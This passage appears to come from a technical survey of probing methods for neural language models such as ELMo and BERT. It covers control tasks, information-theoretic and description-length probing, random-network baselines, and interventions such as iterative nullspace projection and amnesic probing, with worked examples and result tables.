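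The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of probes on the first LSTM layer. The trained LSTM is a bidirectional language model that learned from 63 million sentences. The baseline gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data. The full training set has about 40,000 sentences.

| Task and share of the probe's training data | Most common tag per word | Random LSTM | Trained LSTM |
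|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all its data, an LSTM trained on 63 million sentences beat a random LSTM by only 3 points on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the probe's data, the gap was 20 points, and the random LSTM fell below the baseline. Zhang and Bowman proposed that a random LSTM mixes neighbouring words together in a fixed way, and that a probe with enough examples can memorize which mixtures go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and these probes did better on the random LSTMs than on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging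 therefore can't come from a better record of nearby words.

Belinkov and colleagues had found that a probe predicts parts of speech better from the first layer of a translation network than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs, with accuracies of 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second, so it may come from how LSTM layers are stacked rather than from anything the network learned.

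### Control tasks and selectivity

A random network is a baseline for the representation, while *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks as a baseline for the probe. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, no network could have learned them beforehand.

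Suppose the vocabulary is *the*, *dogs*, *walk* and *ended*, and the tags are determiner, noun and verb. We draw a tag at random for each word and get verb for *the*, determiner for *dogs*, noun for *walk* and verb for *ended*.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| the dogs walk | determiner, noun, verb | verb, determiner, noun |
| the walk ended | determiner, noun, verb | verb, noun, verb |

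*Walk* is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but its control tag is the same in both. To get the control tags right, the probe has to work out from each vector which word it belongs to and memorize that word's tag. If *cats* then turns up in the test sentences, nothing the probe learned about *dogs* will help, and it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

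$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their main experiments used ELMo's first LSTM layer and the Penn Treebank. In a second linguistic task, the probe had to pick the word that each word depends on. The matching control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: it depends on itself, on the first word of the sentence or on the last. The bilinear probe in the table extends a linear probe to pairs of words. Hidden layers in the probes have 1,000 units.

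| Task and probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

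Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on arbitrary tags, which the probe can only memorize. Even the linear probe memorizes many of these tags. Any of these probes could therefore reach 97% accuracy on parts of speech by learning much of the task itself, rather than by reading the information from the model's representations.

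Hewitt and Liang could make the larger probes more selective, but the usual method, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, barely changed the part-of-speech results. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the hidden layers that many researchers used were far larger than this task needed. On dependencies, however, the probe with two hidden layers still did better than the bilinear probe after tuning for selectivity, identifying 92.8% of them compared with 91.0%. This suggests that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

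They then returned to the comparison of ELMo's two layers. Peters and colleagues had found slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer and inferred that lower layers represent syntax better.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
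| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, and layer 2 has higher selectivity by a much larger margin. The hidden-layer probe is slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on the random LSTM, which could suggest that layer 2 encodes nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggested that knowing the word helps in guessing its tag, and that words are easier to identify from layer 1 because it is closer to the input. The higher accuracy on layer 1 would then reflect word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the result doesn't confirm this hypothesis and "merely reopens the question".

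Selectivity can rise even if a layer represents parts of speech no better than before, because control accuracy falls when the layer encodes less information about word identity. Between ELMo's layers, the linear probe's control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%, which accounts for the whole gain in selectivity.

### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that the preference for simple or selective probes was a mistake. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a linguistic label $T$ and a representation $R$:

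$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows the representation and makes perfect use of it. Nobody can compute the second term directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$. A probe provides estimates $q(t \mid r)$ of these probabilities. Its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, here in bits, splits into two parts:

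$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\, \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H_q(T \mid R)$ is at least as large as $H(T \mid R)$, and

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would give a worse estimate of 3.11 bits for the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They called the choice between "the representation encodes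 the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy, since a probe can only learn the task from information that the representation contains.

The same definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose that BERT never produces the same vector for two different occurrences of words, whether in one sentence or in two. Then one could in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence $S$. Processing can't add information, as in Alain and Bengio's inequality for successive layers, so

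$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last quantities are equal, so all of them are, which means BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. The assumption that these vectors are unique is mild. The number of possible sentences is countable and the space of vectors is continuous, so two vectors are extremely unlikely to match exactly (Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers). But the proof doesn't use BERT's training, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as its vectors are unique too.

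A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about English rather than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and wrote that, under their definition, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical". Researchers seemed to care about how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt it themselves.

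### Gains over a word's own vector

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which remove something from the representation. Theirs replace BERT's vector for a word in context with a fixed vector for the same word, for example from fastText, a successor to word2vec. With $c(R)$ for the result, the gain from context is

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

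In theory, $G$ can't be negative, but its estimate can fall below zero because each term is estimated with a separate probe, and the probe on BERT's vectors may be further from perfect than the other one. Each estimate comes from the best of 50 probes of various sizes. The experiments used multilingual BERT and eleven languages, six of which are in the table. The first two columns of numbers show how many bits of uncertainty remain about the part of speech.

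| Language | fastText | BERT | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Czech | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Finnish | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

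For parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over a simple baseline in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in all eleven, but never more than about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT's vectors don't seem to encode much more about syntax than the baseline does.

The percentages understate the gains because they are shares of the total uncertainty, most of which disappears once the word is known. BERT removes about 40% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about English parts of speech, and more than half of what it leaves about English dependency labels. The comparison also put BERT at a disadvantage, since one multilingual model was compared with separate fastText vectors for each language. The negative gains can't be measurements of information, because the paper's own theorem implies that BERT can't contain less information than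 fastText. They show that Turkish parts of speech were easier to extract from fastText using a probe with limited training data, so these experiments were measuring ease of extraction after all.

*Conditional probing* (2021) deals with a related weakness of subtracting one score from another. Suppose there are four equally likely labels, so that identifying one takes two bits. A word's fixed vector reveals one of the bits and its vector in context reveals the other. Each probe is left with one bit of uncertainty, and the difference is zero, although the vector in context contains something entirely new. Conditional probing gives one probe the baseline $B$ together with the representation $\phi(X)$, and the other probe $B$ together with zeros:

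$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

$Y$ is the label and $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of probes the researcher allows, so this measures the information that such a probe can use. In the example it gives one bit. Information in the representation that repeats the baseline adds nothing, because the probe already has the baseline.

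### Is memorization a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues also criticized control tasks for giving every word a single fixed label. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, since *love* can be a noun or a verb. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalize memorization, because learning a language also involves memorizing words.

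Pimentel and colleagues also disagreed with Hewitt and Liang about what one kind of error showed. In names such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, the larger, hidden-layer probe often tagged *Systems* as a plural proper noun, while the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe made this error less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the hidden-layer probe had picked up signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and then combined them itself, which would make it less reliable evidence of what ELMo represents. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer errors overall, so using it carries less risk of misjudging the representation.

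Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy with Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. Rearranged, they give

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the representation contains a lot of information or because the probe is close to perfect. For a single representation, $I(T;R)$ is fixed, so a lower cross-entropy always means a better estimate of it. Most probing studies compare two representations using imperfect probes, and a difference in cross-entropy can then come from the information in the representations or from how close each probe is to perfect.

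Zhu and Rudzicz also claimed, less convincingly, that control tasks and control functions are practically equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks the label depends on the word, and the representation identifies the word. Otherwise no probe could have scored 93% on them. In Zhu and Rudzicz's experment with over 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16 in English, French and Spanish. They considered this good agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations of 0.06 to 0.18, but all of these correlations are low.

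### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct labels high probabilities, she needs

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

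bits, where $x_i$ is a vector and $y_i$ its label. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice has to pay for that as well. The total is the description length. It is small only if a probe can predict the labels well and is also cheap to communicate.

The online code pays for the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first block of labels without any prediction. Both of them train the same probe on this block, and Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks and $m$ labels in the first block, the length is

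$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. Suppose there are 100 labels of four kinds. For the real tags, a probe trained on 10 examples gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and one trained on 30 examples gives it 0.9. For the control tags, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5.

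| Labels | First 10 | Next 20 | Last 70 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real tags | 20 | 20 | 10.6 | 50.6 |
| control tags | 20 | 40 | 70 | 130 |

Even if probes trained on all 100 examples were equally accurate on both tasks, the code for the control tags would still be more than twice as long.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\Big]$$

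Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a narrower one, $\beta$. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to send. Training also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the least selective probe, which has two hidden layers. The table gives code lengths in kilobits (thousands of bits). Encoding the labels without any prediction would take about 5,100 kilobits.

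| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicts the random tags better than the real ones, yet the code for the random tags is much longer. The two codes agree closely although they account for the probe in different ways. The pruned probes are also smaller for the real tags. On layer 1, the last two layers of the probe shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags.

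Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random starting points. The probe on ELMo's layer 1 was more accurate than the probe on layer 2 with one starting point and less accurate with another, but the code for layer 1 was shorter every time. Description length therefore ranks the layers in the opposite order from selectivity, but the two measure different things. Relative to the real tags, the control tags need a longer code on layer 2 than on layer 1, which agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that words are harder to identify from layer 2. Part-of-speech tags are still easier to extract from layer 1.

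Voita and Titov then used the edge-probing tasks to compare ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The next table shows the results for the first layer, with online code lengths in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Code, word vectors only | Code, random | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
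| type of phrase | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1149 | 1081 | 570 |
| dependency label | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| semantic role | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, a difference of 2.1 points in accuracy corresponds to a code that is a third shorter. The random layers still help with several tasks, because mixing neighbouring words in any way provides some context. For coreference, however, the online code is slightly longer with the random layers than with the word vectors.

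The method can distinguish between representations despite Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, because two representations with the same total information can have very different description lengths. The researcher's choices still affect the result, since the variational code depends on the distribution $\alpha$ and the online code depends on how the probe is designed and trained. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, objected that one can always pick an $\alpha$ that favours certain probes.

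### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* proposed reporting the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The frontier can be summarized by the area under it, which is large if simple probes already do well on the representation. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and the frontier consists of two probes, one with complexity 0.2 and 50% accuracy and the other with complexity 0.6 and 80% accuracy. The area is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52.

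They measured a probe's complexity partly by how well it could memorize its training data when the labels were shuffled. For linear probes, they also used the size of the weight matrix. By that measure, the simplest probes did best with one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, and worse with BERT. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity. Taken literally, these results would mean that BERT's representations contain less information about syntax than one-hot vectors do.

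Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argued that the tasks were too easy. A program that looks up each word's label in the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech and 68% of English dependency labels right, which leaves little for context to add. They recommended a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on. On that task, BERT's area under the frontier was 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT, 0.27 to 0.25, but the Marathi treebank has only about 3,000 words of training text.

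This changes how to interpret the small gains for parts of speech that Pimentel and colleagues, from the same research group, had reported a few months earlier. A probing task that can nearly be solved by looking words up in a dictionary is a poor test of a model whose main strength is using context.

### Syntactic probes on nonsense words

On the harder task, a probe can find many dependencies from the meanings of the words. In a sentence with *dog*, *chased* and *ball*, a reader can guess which words depend on which without using grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced words in English test sentences with invented ones that look English and have the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". This left the dependency trees unchanged. Gulordava and colleagues had tested agreement in 2018 on nonsense sentences made of real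 words.

They trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones: the structural probe, which looks for distances in the tree, and the simple parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. The parser's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses only each word and its position.

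The structural probe's results were worse. Its score was the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline ignored the words and always predicted the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

Baselines are high partly because these probes have so little to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if labels and the direction of the links are ignored, but more than a billion if both are included.

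Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, since the probes had learned from normal sentences and may have relied on meaning because it was available. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but there were too few invented words to do this. The language models had also never encountered these words, whose vectors may be unusual in ways that confuse a probe. The experiment is good evidence that a syntactic probe's score on ordinary text reflects meaning as well as syntax, but weak evidence about how much syntax BERT has.

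### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. These results arose by chance because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argued in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research has a deeper form of the same problem. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

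"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" reports an experiment on a BERT with entirely random weights. The input was 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and each sentence's token vectors were averaged. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The salmon result is more spurious than the probe's. If one tests many directions at the 5% level, some will pass by luck, as in the salmon. The probe succeeds because even a random network turns *terrible* and *wonderful* into different vectors, so a probe can find sentiment in them. Its success doesn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

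Méloux and colleagues proposed turning the old random baseline into a formal test. One trains the same probe on the real network and on $B$ copies with different random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the accuracy on the real network and $T^{(b)}$ the accuracy on copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The study used $B = 20$ random copies, so a network that beats all of them gets a p-value of $1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one copy does as well as the network, the p-value rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

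They applied the test to BERT-base. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer did far better than guessing. No layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. They also probed a small language model called Pythia for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained word vectors, but probes on the last layers of the trained model still did clearly better.

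A failed test is not evidence that BERT lacks information about sentiment, particularly with 20 copies and so few sentences. The result also depends on which parts of the copy are random. The copies in the BERT experiments had random word vectors too, so a layer could pass because BERT's word vectors are good, whatever the layers above them do. The Pythia comparison is stricter in this respect, as was Voita and Titov's with ELMo.

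Méloux and colleagues called beating a random network "a very low bar". They think the underlying problem is that many different explanations fit the same measurements, and they cite similar failures in other methods, including sparse autoencoders. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state in advance which questions about the network they want to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. For a linear probe, the question is how the label depends on the vector, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the rate of wrong labels. The researcher could then check whether the data single out one best explanation, and report a margin of uncertainty with it. Méloux and colleagues describe this framework as tentative, but the test against random copies can already be used and needs only a few extra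 training runs of the probe.

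## Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds, 2018 to 2025

To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change the network's training or internal state and measure what happens. Random networks and control tasks can't show this.

### Correcting a network with a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on agreement. They trained probes to predict from its internal state whether a sentence's main verb should be singular or plural. On sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

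They therefore intervened at the subject. They paused the network there, measured the probe's error $L$ against the correct answer, and moved the hidden state $h$ slightly in the direction that reduces this error:

$$h' = h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

They changed the memory cell in the same way and let the network process the rest of the sentence normally. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*, the network had given the wrong form, *suggest*, a slightly higher score than *suggests* (−5.70 compared with −5.75). After the intervention, *suggest* scored −6.44 and *suggests* −5.69, while the scores of the words in between hardly changed.

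The method is not a practical way to correct errors, because it requires the right answer in advance. The result is fairly strong evidence that the LSTM uses what the probe found, since a small change in a direction taken from the probe affected a verb several words later. But grammatical number is a favourable case, because a language model needs it to predict verb forms.

### Properties the task doesn't need

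Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the opposite case, in which a property can't help a model with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example. They did the same with pairs whose subjects were all singular and with pairs whose objects were all singular, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing gives 50%.

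| Property | Ordinary training pairs | Property held constant | Held constant, no pre-trained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.1 |
| number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 69.1 |
| number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of that accuracy came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with, but it stayed above 50% without them.

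In an artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep irrelevant information.

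Ravichander and colleagues suggested that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, although Shi and colleagues had shown with an autoencoder that a probe can fail even when the information is there. The networks Ravichander and colleagues studied were also small and trained for a single task. BERT is trained to predict words, and almost any property of a word might help with that. To find out which properties BERT uses, researchers needed a way to remove a property from its representations.

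### Iterative nullspace projection

One common removal method, adversarial training, requires retraining the network, so it is unsuitable for studying a finished model. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced and tested mainly on gender bias, changes only the vectors. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
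2. Remove from every vector the part that this classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always giving the most common label.

For a property with two values, the classifier scores a vector $x$ by its product with a weight vector $w$. The second step multiplies every $x$ by

$$P = I - \frac{w\,w^{T}}{w^{T}w}$$

After the projection, $w^{T}Px = 0$ for every $x$, so the classifier gives all vectors the same score. The method is named after the nullspace, which is the set of vectors the classifier scores as zero.

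Suppose we want to remove grammatical number from four invented vectors of two numbers each.

| Word | Vector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| dogs | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| cats | (2, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 0) |

INLP's usual classifier, a support vector machine, finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Here the result is $w = (1, 0)$, so the first round sets the first number to zero. A new classifier can still get three of the four words right by labelling everything above 5 as plural, so INLP continues. The second round removes the second number, and with it the difference between cats and dogs. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and don't vanish after two rounds, but every extra round risks removing something unrelated.

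Ravfogel and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove gender from GloVe vectors over 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore removes only what a linear classifier can find. However, it finds gender information that people choosing word pairs by hand would miss. After ten rounds, linear accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as *he* and *she*.

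### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. If BERT uses part of speech, for example, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed. They removed a property from the vectors in BERT-base's last layer, passed the vectors on to the output stage and counted how often BERT's top prediction was the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT was right 94% of the time before anything was removed.

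Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy just as much as removing the property did, the original drop is not evidence that BERT uses the property. The second restores the property by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each cleaned vector and retraining the output stage. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the drop. They call this control selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

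The table gives accuracies in percent. The last three columns are for word prediction.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Random removal | Targeted removal | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
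| named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Removing fine-grained part of speech had the most striking effect. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% when random directions were removed, and adding the labels back raised it to 92.7%. Some scores in the last column exceed 94% because the labels provide extra information. Adding them to intact vectors also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so 92.7% isn't quite a full recovery.

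Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels matter too, but their evidence is weak. INLP had removed all but 30 of the 768 directions, removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much, and adding the labels back raised accuracy only to 73.8%.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that BERT encodes but apparently does not use. Probes found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

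Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, and the losses are not strictly comparable because INLP removed 22 directions for one property and 738 for another. *Much Easier Said Than Done* also found only a weak relationship, in image classifiers, between the units that probes identified as important and those whose removal did damage.

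### Which words depend on part of speech

The researchers repeated the tests with the word masked, as in BERT's training. Removing fine-grained part of speech then lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 6.0%, while random removal lowered it to 24.7%. For dependency labels, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy to 4.7%, because INLP had removed everything.

With the 12 broad tags, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the type of word. Accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example *and* with *rotate* and *of* with *say*. It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and for 3,982 after it. These errors are stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy alone, because one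 would expect them from a model that could no longer use part-of-speech information.

In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) found that translation networks translated 76 to 82% of figurative idioms word for word. Intervening in the network as it processed an idiom turned some of the remaining translations into word-for-word ones.

### The layer pipeline again

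Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and ran the later layers on the result. This tests the pipeline claim more directly than the layer weights and score gains that Tenney, Das and Pavlick used. If BERT processes parts of speech early, removing part-of-speech information from the early layers should do the most harm.

With visible words, by contrast, removing the broad tags hurt word prediction most at layer 11 of 12, where accuracy was 41 points lower than after random removal. Yet probes could extract the tags from every layer with over 80% accuracy. Named entities also mattered most at layer 11, which does fit the pipeline. With masked words, the broad tags mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, and named entities mattered most at layer 4. The order of processing therefore seems to depend on whether BERT can see the word. The comparison with the pipeline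 study isn't exact, because that study used BERT-large.

Removing a property from a middle layer also doesn't fully remove it from later layers. When the researchers removed the broad tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had largely recovered the information, presumably from other words or from traces that a linear classifier couldn't detect. A small effect from removing a property in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't need it there.

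### Removing less

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argued that INLP removes far more than necessary. Its classifier depends mainly on the few vectors closest to the boundary, so a direction that separates those may do little to the rest. Their alternative, mean projection, uses all the vectors. It removes the direction between the two groups' averages,

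$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

so that both groups have the same average afterwards.

In their test on gendered words, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. The full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of random words, while mean projection changed 8.

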